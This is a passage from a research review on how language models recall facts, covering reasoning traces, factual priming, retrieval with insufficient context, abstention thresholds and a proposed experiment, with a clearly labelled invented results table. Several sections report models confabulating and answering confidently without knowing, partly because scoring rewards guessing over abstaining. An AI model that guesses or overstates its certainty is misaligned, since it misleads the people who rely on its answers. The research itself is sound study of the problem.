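On SimpleQA-Verified, the model got 20.6% right on a single attempt without reasoning and 26.2% with the filler. On EntityQuestions, the filler raised its score from 45.7% to 55.4%. To test whether the model did better only because it had more training in reasoning mode, the researchers also tried a trace with only one "Let me think." The model did worse with this than with the long filler, so length itself must have helped. On SimpleQA-Verified, performance improved until the filler made the input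 about 2,000 tokens long, then declined.

One question was when the National Inventors Hall of Fame inducted Mary Engle Pennington. The model answered 2019 without reasoning and 2018, the correct year, with reasoning, although in its trace it only restated the question and planned a web search it could not carry out. It also answered 2018 with the long filler, but gave a wrong answer with the single sentence.

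With its real traces, the model got about 27.9% and 56.9% right on nearly the same two sets of questions, so on a single attempt filler achieved most of the gain from reasoning. This counts against the view that reasoning is mainly context reinstatement, since "Let me think." restores nothing from the source. But over the full range of *k*, no amount of filler matched real reasoning, so the content of the traces must matter too.

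### Related facts as cues

Gekhman and colleagues noticed that the traces often contained facts related to the question. They call the benefit of these facts "factual priming", by analogy with spreading activation, the idea that thinking of one concept makes related concepts easier to recall.

To test this, they used another model to extract the facts from each reasoning trace, then removed any that repeated the question or gave away either the right answer or the answer the model had settled on. With reasoning off, Gemini-2.5-Flash did considerably better when given the remaining facts than when given filler of a similar length. When they put the facts in place of the reasoning trace, the model again did better than with filler, and on EntityQuestions it did as well as with full reasoning, using far less text.

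The filter left in facts that mentioned the answer in some other connection, and these could have drawn attention to it. When the researchers removed every fact that mentioned the answer, the benefit shrank, but the list still helped more than filler.

Their clearest example is the question "What is the name of the 10th King of Nepal?" Without reasoning, the model answered "Jitari Malla". With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev. The researchers then turned reasoning off and gave the model the other nine kings from its list, and it still named Birendra. When they replaced the list with filler of the same length, it named the seventh king.

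A list of nine kings is probably a good cue because the model will have seen such lists in training, followed by Birendra's name. Like the passage about Love and Money, the list also rules out wrong answers, including the seventh king. The experiment can't separate these two effects, but ruling out nine kings would not let the model name the tenth if it had never stored his name.

### When a recalled fact is false

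Gekhman and colleagues then used a model with web search to check the facts in every trace. They kept the traces whose facts it could confirm or refute, and separated those with only true facts from those with at least one false fact.

| Facts in the trace | Correct final answers, SimpleQA-Verified | Correct final answers, EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| All true | 41.4% | 71.1% |
| At least one false | 26.4% | 32.2% |

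This pattern could come from hard questions even if the false facts did no harm. A model that knows little about an obscure painter will probably get both the painter's early life and the answer wrong. The researchers therefore compared traces for the same question, using only questions with at least ten traces that contained false facts and ten that contained only true ones. They plotted each question's success rate with false facts against its success rate with only true ones, and fitted a line. The slope was 0.84 for SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 for EntityQuestions.

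If the line passed through zero, a slope of 0.84 would mean that a question with a 50% success rate after true facts had a 42% success rate after a false one. This difference is much smaller than the one in the table, so the difficulty of the questions seems to explain a good part of the original gap. A success rate based on ten or twenty traces is also imprecise, and imprecision in the rates on the horizontal axis pulls the slope below 1 even if false facts do no harm.

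The comparison doesn't prove that false facts cause wrong answers, because nobody assigned the false facts to traces at random. The model may sometimes misread the question or confuse two people with similar names, and either mistake could produce both the false fact and the wrong answer. The model may also write longer traces when it is unsure, and longer traces have more chances to include a false fact. A better test would change one true fact in a trace to a false one, leave the rest unchanged and have the model answer again.

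The fact-checking could also distort the comparison. The researchers told the checking model to mark a fact as incorrect if it found no supporting evidence, so some obscure but true facts may have counted as false. They checked 20 of its labels by hand and agreed with all of them, but 20 is too few to rule out a modest error rate.

False facts can help identify wrong answers, whether or not they cause them. Gekhman and colleagues calculated how often the model would answer correctly if it used only certain traces.

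| Traces used | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| Those that state facts | 30.2% | 58.4% |
| Those that state only true facts | 31.3% | 59.8% |

These gains of about three percentage points come from a simulation. Using the method would mean searching the web for every fact in a trace, and anyone who can do that could usually search for the answer instead. The researchers suggest that developers could reward models during training for recalling true facts, which would avoid the searches when the model is used.

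### Cues without an event behind them

A model that recalls its own context resembles the witnesses who remembered more after sketching the event. Dando and colleagues explain that a sketch can bring back features of the event that mattered to the individual witness. A sketch can contain mistakes, but the witness was there and can draw on a memory of the event.

A model has no record of reading the article, so it must generate the context from the same weights as the answer. If it has stored little about a subject, both the context and the answer are likely to be poor. Invented context may also seem to support the answer. A reader who sees five specific facts followed by a name may trust the name more, even though the model could have made up the facts and the name.

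Experiments on forced confabulation are a closer human parallel. *External and internal influences yield similar memory effects* describes the first of these, in which children and adults watched a film clip and then answered questions about it. Some had to answer every question, guessing if necessary, including questions about things not in the clip, such as what a thief had stolen when nothing was stolen. A week later, the experimenters asked them what they had seen and what they had only talked about. Making up details can leave people with false memories. A model's weights don't change when it invents a detail, but the detail stays in the text it uses to produce the answer.

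Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, found examples of this in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. Asked about an award, the model considered a few possibilities and abstained when set to think briefly. When set to think for longer, it suggested "maybe in 2005", referred to a CV and a list of award holders that it could not consult, and became "fairly sure" of 2005, which was wrong. Across SimpleQA, its wrong answers first appeared on average 46% of the way through the trace at the low setting and 17% at the high setting, so most of the reasoning in the longer traces came after the wrong answer had appeared.

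### More right answers and more wrong ones

Gekhman and colleagues did not count abstentions separately, so their results can't show whether reasoning changes a model's reporting threshold. Zhao and colleagues, who did count them, gave models 800 questions from SimpleQA and told most of the models to answer only when sure. The table shows three models given this instruction. "Off" for GPT-5 means its minimal setting, at which it generated no reasoning.

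| Model | Thinking | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Output accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Off | 20.1% | 24.5% | 55.4% | 45% |
| GPT-5 | On | 41.4% | 14.9% | 43.7% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Off | 12.6% | 29.1% | 58.3% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | On | 22.4% | 48.1% | 29.5% | 32% |
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 3.8% | 77.1% | 19.1% | 5% |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 3.3% | 30.0% | 66.7% | 10% |

With thinking, GPT-5 gave twice as many correct answers and fewer wrong ones. A change in its threshold for answering alone can't explain this, so it must have recalled more, judged its answers better, or both. Qwen3-8B recalled no more with thinking than without it, but abstained far more often.

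Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly doubled its correct answers but added about two wrong answers for every extra correct one. Its output accuracy hardly changed. Either it recalled somewhat more and also lowered its threshold for answering, or its confidence was such a poor guide to correctness that the answers it had previously withheld were no less accurate than the ones it gave. The model was limited to 256 thinking tokens in this test, which sometimes cut its reasoning short.

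Once a model was already thinking, more thinking brought little benefit. Across 14 models, longer traces did not consistently produce more correct answers, and for several models they produced more wrong ones. With gpt-oss-20b on SimpleQA, 95% of the new errors were on questions it had declined to answer after less thinking. Zhao and colleagues also argue mathematically that thinking can't add information about a fact beyond what the weights already contain. Thinking can help a model find a stored fact, but if the fact isn't stored, more thinking can only change whether the model answers.

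Thinking can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, compared Qwen3-8B's answers to TriviaQA questions with thinking off and on. Thinking corrected the answer to 11.7% of the questions and made it wrong for 7.5%. With thinking off, the model correctly answered that Australia administers Christmas Island. With thinking on, it confused the island with British territories and answered the United Kingdom. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, because sampling is partly random and the model might also give different answers to the same question on two runs with thinking off.

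Comparisons between models are harder to interpret. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) notes that the developers of DeepSeek-R1 reported better results on SimpleQA, while OpenAI reported more hallucination from its reasoning model o3. It attributes such differences partly to how developers train their models after pretraining. *PhantomBench* (2026) asks about things that do not exist, so any answer that treats them as real is a confabulation. Reasoning models confabulated more than other models on this test, although they were more likely to abstain when asked directly whether the thing existed. Letting a model reason more did not make it confabulate more, which suggests that something else about these models, such as their training, is partly responsible.

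### Training a model to recall

Developers have mostly trained reasoning models on mathematics and programming, where each step follows from the last. To remember a name, a model may need to write a different kind of text. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found a small sign that models don't reason about facts as well as they could. Adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised gpt-oss-20b's score on TriviaQA from 60.1% to 61.2% and GPT-5.2's from 90.8% to 91.5%. The same instruction did not help three of the four models with mathematics.

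They then trained gpt-oss-20b with reinforcement learning on TriviaQA questions. The model reasoned before answering, and its reward depended almost entirely on whether the final answer was right. Its score on new TriviaQA questions rose from 60.1% to 70.0%. Its scores also rose on other question sets, from 30.7% to 34.9% on Natural Questions and from 25.5% to 27.6% on HotpotQA. The rise on SimpleQA, from 3.5% to 4.1%, could be due to chance.

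The traces became slightly longer, from an average of 94 to 107 tokens on TriviaQA, but Ma and Hewitt saw no improvement in the reasoning. The original model had attributed *Plain Tales from the Hills* to "Abdul Hamid", whom it described as a Pakistani writer. The trained model answered "Rudyard Kipling" without recalling any related facts. Asked where a dam was, it considered Mexico, Venezuela, Vietnam and Colombia before returning to Mexico, the correct answer.

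Training may therefore have improved recall without improving the context that the model writes for itself. *Beyond Reasoning* supports this possibility, because its reinforcement learning improved recall even though the model was not allowed to write any reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) also objects that Ma and Hewitt did not separate better access from what the model may have picked up from the training questions. In its own experiment, training on rare facts helped the model recall common facts of other kinds that it had previously failed to produce, which is better evidence of improved access.

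In *From Storage to Access*, Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026) separated recalling facts from using them. They trained one model to write facts that might connect a question to its answer, then gave those facts to a second model that they did not train. Both models also received a few retrieved facts, excluding any that contained the answer. With Qwen2.5-7B, the second model's average score on three sets of multi-step questions rose from 24.4% to 31.3%. Only the added facts had changed, so they must have caused the improvement. But the first model could write the answer into its facts, so the second may sometimes have only had to copy it. On four other sets of questions, the method scored 33.9%, while the same model without extra training scored 38.2% by reciting a passage.

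None of these training methods rewarded a model for abstaining. Ma and Hewitt gave a wrong answer and an abstention the same score, and so did Wang and colleagues when they trained models to keep the benefits of thinking without spoiling correct answers. By Koriat and Goldsmith's reasoning, someone who loses nothing by being wrong should answer every question, however unsure they are. A model trained this way may recall more, but the training also rewards it for lowering its reporting threshold.

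## Retrieved context, and why it can make a model answer without knowing

In many chatbots, a program searches for documents that seem relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation. Unlike the facts a model writes out for itself, these documents can supply information that the model never stored. This is useful to someone who wants an answer, but it makes it harder to test what the model remembers, because a correct answer may have come from the documents.

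A document informs if it contains the answer to a question, and only reminds if it covers the same subject without answering it. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives an example of each. The question is which laboratory had a room 404, supposedly the source of the web's "Page Not Found" code. One document places the room at CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva. The other explains that a 404 error means a server can't find a page, perhaps because of a typing error or because someone moved the page.

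A model that answers "CERN" after the first document may just be repeating what it read, as a witness might repeat a detail from someone else's statement. Only the second document tests recall, because it omits the name and the model has to get it from its weights. The second document also carries a greater risk of confabulation, because it closely fits the question but leaves the model to fill in the answer.

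### Answers with too little information

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured what models do with each kind of document. It calls a context sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question, whether or not that answer is true. The CERN document qualifies, although the story about the room is a myth. People labelled 115 question-document pairs by this definition, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the same label to 93% of them. The researchers then used Gemini to label about 1,450 questions from three datasets.

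"Insufficient" context includes contradictory information and documents that give part of the answer, as well as documents that act as reminders. The table shows results for the 115 pairs that people labelled, 63 with sufficient context and 52 with insufficient context.

| Model | Context | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Output accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Sufficient | 82.5% | 12.7% | 4.8% | 87% |
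| GPT-4o | Insufficient | 23.1% | 15.4% | 61.5% | 60% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Sufficient | 84.1% | 14.3% | 1.6% | 85% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Insufficient | 9.6% | 40.4% | 50.0% | 19% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Sufficient | 85.7% | 3.2% | 11.1% | 96% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Insufficient | 9.6% | 36.5% | 53.8% | 21% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion parameters | Sufficient | 71.4% | 25.4% | 3.2% | 74% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion parameters | Insufficient | 9.6% | 34.6% | 55.8% | 22% |

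With insufficient context, the models abstained at least half the time. But when they answered, all except GPT-4o were wrong about four times out of five. Each question accounts for about two percentage points, so the results are too rough to rank the models.

To tell whether the documents caused these wrong answers, we also need to know what the models do without them. Joren and colleagues give full figures for a small model, Mistral 7B, on two datasets whose questions usually require combining several facts. Some of the retrieved documents were sufficient and others were not.

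| Dataset | Documents | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musique | None | 6.6% | 63.6% | 29.8% |
| Musique | Retrieved | 28.8% | 59.4% | 11.8% |
| HotPotQA | None | 32.0% | 60.4% | 7.6% |
| HotPotQA | Retrieved | 46.6% | 44.2% | 9.2% |

Mistral already guessed at most questions without documents, so adding them could hardly make it guess more, and its wrong answers became less common. Models that abstained more often without documents had more room to abstain less. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question without documents but only 18.6% with them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, and GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%. The paper doesn't name the dataset for these figures. Claude's 52% can hardly be an average over any of the three datasets, since the paper's other results imply that Claude got at least half of each right with documents and so could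 have declined at most half.

A fall in abstention is welcome if the documents contain the answers. More worryingly, Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly without context and 66.1% with insufficient context. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the first figure covers a whole dataset and the second covers only the questions for which the search didn't retrieve enough information, which may be harder.

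Harder questions can't explain the whole rise, though. The figures must come from Musique or from FreshQA, a set of questions about current facts, because Gemma did too well on HotPotQA to be wrong 66% of the time. About 55% of Musique's questions and 23% of FreshQA's had insufficient context. Even if all of Gemma's wrong answers without documents were to those questions, its error rate on them would have been at most 18% in Musique or 45% in FreshQA. Adding documents that lacked the answer must therefore have produced many new errors.

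Joren and colleagues suggest that context of any kind makes a model more confident. This would be the machine equivalent of a lower reporting threshold, as one would expect from generic context.

On the three larger datasets, GPT-4o still answered between 44% and 61% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient. It probably knew many of the answers anyway, but Joren and colleagues also found correct answers to questions that a model had got wrong without documents. The documents could have reminded the model of the answer, or it could have guessed correctly. One of their examples asks which of two bands has more members, and a model can get that right half the time by guessing.

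Another example is closer to real recall. The question asks which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* played in the television series *Married... with Children*. The documents name the film's actresses but not the role. The model can use the actress's name from the documents as a cue to recall her role. Joren and colleagues describe several such types of question but don't count them, so the study can't show how often documents helped a model remember.

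They also tried to reduce wrong answers with a separate program that used the sufficiency label and the model's own confidence to decide when to withhold an answer. This raised output accuracy by 2 to 10%. Training Mistral on examples that included "I don't know" made it abstain less often, on at most 2.2% of questions compared with 9 to 12% before. *Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* (Wang, Ma and Kumar, 2025) found that retrieving more text can also make answers worse, because longer contexts bring in irrelevant information. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a system that keeps searching until it has sufficient context.

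### When the prompt contradicts a learned fact

Documents can also contain false answers. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 open models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about Poland's capital. A model could answer from memory (Warsaw) or from the prompt (London).

Across six kinds of fact, the models gave the memorised answer 24% of the time on average. The figure was 58% for official languages and 7% for company headquarters. Some of this variation reflects what the models had stored, since the smallest ones could not say who wrote particular books even without a false statement in the prompt. Larger models generally relied more on memory. In Pythia, a family of research models, repeating the false statement once made models of every size follow it at least 85% of the time. A fluent passage elaborating on the false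 claim made all 31 models more likely to repeat it, by a median of 19 percentage points.

The wording of the request had an even larger effect. Qwen3-14B had memorised the capitals but never gave them when the request was laid out as a question and answer. When the request ended with "The capital of Poland is", the model gave the memorised capital 71% of the time, and adding "Of course" to the front raised this to 95%.

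One explanation is that a question straight after a statement resembles a reading exercise, whereas a plain sentence resembles the text the model learned the capital from. That would fit Jang and colleagues' finding that small models recalled capitals best in the wording they were trained on. "Of course" may also work by signalling that common knowledge should follow.

Fouilhé and colleagues then put an unrelated passage about plant cells between the false statement and the question. With 128 tokens of this text, a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters followed the false statement in 93% of its answers, up from 29%. But the same text lowered that share in other models, by 28 percentage points in Qwen3-4B and 39 in a small Ministral model. The passage consistently shifted answers from memory towards the prompt only in Pythia models with more than a billion parameters.

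The most relevant passage for context reinstatement was a Wikipedia description of the country with the capital's name removed, which could cue the answer without stating it. The evidence on its effect is unclear, because the paper's main text reports that longer descriptions made Pythia models follow the false statement less often, while its appendix says they did not seem to affect the balance. Even a clear drop would not prove better recall, since a model could avoid the false answer, "London", by naming a third city. The study didn't measure abstention.

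Witnesses also adopt false details from other people. In the experiment that mentioned a "green backpack", about half of the misled students later repeated what they had been told. The students had to remember the false detail, but a model still has it in the prompt when it answers.

### What switches off "I don't know"

In a 2025 study on its Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic traced what happens inside Claude 3.5 Haiku when it answers a question it should decline. One example used the unfamiliar name Michael Batkin. When the researchers gave the model the start of a sentence about the sport Batkin plays, without the usual chat format, it continued with "Pickleball". When they asked in chat format, it replied that it had no definitive record of such a person.

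The researchers explained the second response using features, which are patterns of internal activity that they could link to particular concepts. "Can't answer" features were active by default in chats, and features for unfamiliar names strengthened them. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activated "known answer" features, which suppressed the "can't answer" features and let the model reply "Basketball". When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features for a question about Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport, in one case chess.

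A model can recognise a name without knowing the answer to a question about it. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that Karpathy did not write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. The familiar name had apparently switched off the model's default of declining, although the model could not name a paper with any confidence.

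The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. They had to change the features by large amounts to get clear effects, and activating the features for unfamiliar names did not make the model decline the question about Jordan.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had earlier found similar signals in smaller open models. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Some features were active almost only for known names and others almost only for unknown ones.

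They then altered these signals while Gemma 2 2B answered 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the "unknown" signal made the model decline nearly all of them. Removing that signal from the weights made it decline far fewer. Strengthening the "known" signal reduced refusals only slightly, but it led the model to invent details about a made-up player called Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in larger models.

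The "unknown" signal also interfered with recall by weakening the attention that normally carries facts about a name to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. So if context made a name seem more familiar, it could both improve access to stored facts and make the model more likely to attempt an answer, and the two effects would be hard to separate in an experiment.

Neither study tested whether restored context triggers these signals, so that link is an inference. It is reasonable because people in Hanczakowski and colleagues' experiments also said "don't know" less often after seeing cues that were merely familiar. A direct test would put a passage about basketball before the question about Michael Batkin and check whether the "can't answer" features weakened.

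Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, come closer to the case of a document that reminds. They tested ten open models on three sets of questions, including some with passages that lacked the answer and others from which someone had removed a supporting document. Just before each model produced its first word, they calculated

margin = highest score for a token that starts an answer − highest score for a token that starts an abstention

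A positive margin means that the model leans towards answering, and the margin's sign matched what the model then did 97.6% of the time. In a random pair of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the answerable one had the higher margin about 81% of the time. The models therefore had some information about which questions they could not answer, but the margin was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable ones.

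Nguyen and colleagues traced this to a small share of each model's components, typically about 5%. Those in earlier layers favoured answering, and those in later layers counteracted them, often too weakly. A simple classifier using these components' activity made the right choice 12.2 percentage points more often than the model did. The study didn't compare the same question with and without its passage, so it can't show whether the passage caused the earlier layers to favour answering.

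The wording of a question can lead a model to answer without knowing, even when no document is supplied. In *PhantomBench*, the main group of models invented a meaning for 33.4% of nonexistent concepts when asked what they meant, but when asked whether the concepts existed, the models said yes for only 16.2%. Asking what something means presupposes that it exists, which may act as a small piece of misleading context.

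### Rewards for guessing

Models may also guess because developers reward them for it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares a model to a student taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so the student should never leave an answer blank. Most popular tests of language models are scored this way, and developers choose training methods partly by the results.

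The published version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), illustrates the problem with two OpenAI models on the SimpleQA questions. o4-mini answered almost every question and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors, but o4-mini had slightly more correct answers, so it would rank higher on a leaderboard that counted only those.

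Kalai and colleagues also show mathematically why pretraining alone leads models to invent some facts. In a simplified setting, a model's rate of false answers is at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Restored context seems most useful for rare facts, which a pretrained model is also most likely to invent.

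The argument about incentives explains why models guess in general. It would explain why they guess more after reading an insufficient document only if training has also taught them that a document in the prompt usually contains the answer. That seems plausible, since many reading tests put the answer in the document, but Kalai and colleagues did not test it.

They propose stating the scoring rule in the prompt. A right answer scores one point, a wrong one scores nothing and an abstention scores *t*, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above *t*. With *t* at 0.75, this has the same effect as deducting three points for an error and giving nothing for an abstention. Koriat and Goldsmith gave their students a similar choice with money, and the students became more selective when errors cost more.

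### Telling a model not to guess

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested whether models follow such a rule. The main experiment used 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With *t* at 0.75, models given only the rule abstained on an average of 20% of questions. Adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%.

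With the extra line, the models abstained much more, but the threshold had little effect. Raising *t* from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point, and in the wrong direction. Other changes in wording had a much larger effect. For example, with *t* at 0.75, asking for a brief answer cut abstention to 9%. WikiProfile's instruction to respond only with the answer may have had a similar effect.

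Moon compared the extra line with a rule applied outside the model. The model had to answer every question, then judge in a fresh chat whether its answer was correct. A program converted that judgement into a probability and kept the answer only if the probability exceeded the threshold.

| What controlled abstention | Threshold | Questions answered | Output accuracy | Correct answers per 100 questions, approximately |
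|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I abstain" line | 50% | 7% | 82% | 6 |
| "I abstain" line | 75% | 9% | 84% | 8 |
| "I abstain" line | 90% | 8% | 81% | 6 |
| Outside rule | 50% | 46% | 71% | 33 |
| Outside rule | 75% | 17% | 82% | 14 |
| Outside rule | 90% | 4% | 89% | 4 |

When forced to answer, the models got 35% to 61% of questions right. The "I abstain" line therefore made their answers more reliable but suppressed most of the correct ones. The outside rule did respond to the threshold, but it needed questions with known answers to set the probabilities. When Moon set the probabilities on one dataset and applied them to another, the rule sometimes scored worse than abstaining on everything.

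Larger models respond to the threshold somewhat better. Kalai and colleagues stated the rule to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all of which have since had successors. As Moon reports, the four models abstained more as the threshold rose, but they all scored worse than a model that always abstains when *t* was 0.75 or 0.9. One can work out what this means for their accuracy:

score − *t* = share of questions answered × (output accuracy − *t*)

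The left side was negative, so output accuracy must have been below 75% at the first threshold and below 90% at the second. The models had adjusted to the stakes, but not enough to reach either level.

Offering models a way to abstain doesn't always have as strong an effect as it did in Moon's experiment. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) removed the correct option from multiple-choice medical questions and included "insufficient information" among the choices. Even the models that abstained most chose that option less than 40% of the time. The remaining options were plausible answers, so they may have had a similar effect to the documents that lacked an answer in Joren and colleagues' study.

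Training may do more than instructions. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) rewarded models for saying "I don't know" during reinforcement learning. A moderate reward significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of correct ones, particularly in larger models.

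## How to test for better recall without added confabulation

The WikiProfile benchmark restored the source text but gave models little opportunity to abstain. Joren and colleagues counted abstentions, but many of their documents contained the answer. A proper test has to establish what the model learned, restore context that omits the answer, and allow the model to answer "I don't know", all in one experiment.

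### Two sets of facts and three contexts

The experiment needs about 1,000 facts that the model learned and an equal number of *unseen* facts, which were invented and never appeared in its training. The model has nothing to remember about an unseen fact, so any specific answer is a confabulation.

Researchers ask about each fact three times, each time in a fresh chat and after a different passage of the same length. For example, they might ask who designed the lighthouse in the invented town of Port Ellery.

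| Context | What the model reads before the question |
|---|---|
| Neutral | A passage about something unrelated, such as soil |
| Restored | The opening of the Port Ellery article, up to the designer's name |
| Mismatched | The opening of an article about another lighthouse, up to its designer's name |

Comparing the mismatched context with the neutral one shows the effect of reading about lighthouses in general. If Nairne's argument holds for models, such reading should make the model answer more often but not more accurately. Comparing the restored context with the mismatched one shows what this particular article adds.

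A mismatched passage can itself cause errors, because the model may copy a name from it. Researchers can count the wrong answers that repeat a name from the passage. The instruction permitting abstention must stay the same throughout, since Moon found that small changes in wording affected abstention far more than the stated threshold did.

### Planting the facts

Researchers can be surest of what a model has learned if they train it on the facts themselves. They could write 2,000 articles about invented places, choose half at random, and train a copy of an open model on them. The remaining articles would supply the unseen facts. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) used a similar split between invented facts that a model had learned and others withheld from it. If researchers also trained a second copy on the other half, each article would be in the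 training data of one copy but not the other, so an article with an easily guessed answer would not favour either the learned or the unseen set.

The invented names should look real. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) made up places such as "Bergadena" from parts of Bergamo and Pasadena. Some invented names will turn out to exist, so *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) checked its cities and countries against the place-name database GeoNames and searched the web. It still could not guarantee that every name was absent from the models' training data, because developers don't fully disclose that data.

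An experiment in *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) shows why the unseen facts are necessary. The researchers trained models on documents about fictional events and held back a third of the events. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose almost as much for the held-back events as for the events in training. The models may have learned what answers in this fictional world tend to look like, or the documents may have overlapped more than the researchers intended. If the researchers had tested only the events in training, the whole improvement would have looked like learned facts.

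The names of unseen subjects must also not appear elsewhere in the training text. In *It's All Training* (2026), a model trained only on synthetic text abstained on 67% of prompts about 600 subjects whose articles the researchers had held back, but on 59% of those where the subject's name had appeared in training. A second model also abstained less on the subjects with mentions, so those subjects may be better known. But a passing mention could also make a model more willing to answer questions about a subject it never learned about.

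Researchers also need to decide how many documents should contain each fact. A single article gives the clearest context to restore, but the model may not learn the fact well enough to use it. Kirchenbauer and colleagues' models memorised terse outlines of the events almost perfectly, but answered questions better after training on varied news stories, blog posts and encyclopedia entries. Researchers could also vary the number of documents within the experiment, since restored context should help most with facts that appear in only a few.

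It is safer to keep all the planted facts, even though the model never stored some of them, than to keep only those it clearly learned. *TRAK* (2023), which traces answers to training examples, treats a fact as new if the model answers correctly only after training. Applying that rule here would discard every fact that the model stored but could not produce, and those are the facts that restored context might recover. Selecting facts by whether the model produces them with the restored passage would instead bias the result in favor of restored context.

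### Ruling out other explanations

More correct answers after the restored passage could have several causes besides better access to memory.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman and colleagues found that the extra computation from meaningless filler helped recall, so the context passage and the neutral passage must be equally long. But no filler is completely neutral. In Fouilhé and colleagues' study, an unrelated passage made some models rely more on the prompt and others less. *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) found that models consistently recalled fewer facts when a question was part of a short story, such as one about a traveller heading for Germany's capital, than when the question named the country directly. The experiment should therefore use at least two kinds of neutral text, and also ask each question with no passage at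 all.

The restored passage may make the answer easier to guess. Testing the copy of the model that never learned the article shows how much easier. Suppose that copy names the right designer for 10 of the 1,000 facts with neutral context and for 40 with the restored passage. Guessing could then explain about 30 of any extra correct answers that the copy that learned the facts gives with the restored passage.

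**Leaked answers.** A search for the designer's name can confirm that the passage doesn't contain it, but will miss a nickname or a phrase such as "the architect of the town hall". Kirchenbauer and colleagues had GPT-4o answer each question with and without the fictional document, and kept only the questions it could not answer without the document. A similar test for leaks would give only the shortened passage to a model that wasn't trained on the document. If the model often answers correctly, a person should read the passage to find out why.

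A clearly written opening about lighthouses might help a model answer any question about them, whether or not the model learned from that passage. To test this, researchers could teach some copies of the model a fact through a news story and others the same fact through a blog post, then ask every copy about it after the news story's opening and again after the blog post's. If matching matters, each copy should do better with the opening of the text it learned from. *Drawing on Memory* (2026) is an example of a study that misses this distinction. It had an AI agent describe a scene whenever it saved a written note and reconstruct that scene when answering. Because the agent always did both, the study could not tell whether the scenes helped at encoding, at retrieval or at both.

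### A worked example

The table gives invented results for 1,000 learned and 1,000 unseen facts, with two possible outcomes for the restored context.

| Context | Learned: correct | Learned: wrong | Learned: abstained | Unseen: answered | Output accuracy, learned facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 500 | 200 | 300 | 200 | 71% |
| Restored, outcome A | 600 | 150 | 250 | 200 | 80% |
| Restored, outcome B | 600 | 300 | 100 | 450 | 67% |

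Both outcomes produce 100 more correct answers, so a test that counts only correct answers would rate them equally. Only outcome A improves recall without adding confabulation, because wrong answers fall and the model confabulates about unseen facts no more often than before. In outcome B, the model gives 100 more wrong answers and more than doubles its confabulations about unseen facts.

Outcome B looks much like a lower reporting threshold. If we count an answer about an unseen fact as a false alarm, the model separates learned from unseen facts about as well as before (d' of 1.41, compared with 1.37), but its criterion is much looser. A prompt can easily have this effect. In *Represented but misread* (2026), models judged whether texts were written by AI, and telling them that AI-written texts were more common usually shifted the criterion but changed d' by only 0.14 on average.

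Output accuracy distinguishes these two outcomes, but it would not detect a third outcome in which the results for learned facts match outcome A while the model answers 450 questions about unseen facts. Output accuracy on the learned facts would still be 80%, although confabulation had more than doubled.

The experiment also has to be large enough to detect a rise in confabulation. With 1,000 unseen facts, a count of 200 confabulated answers has a margin of error of about 25, so an experiment that finds no increase could still have missed a small one. Researchers should decide in advance how large an increase they would accept.

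### Accuracy at the same coverage

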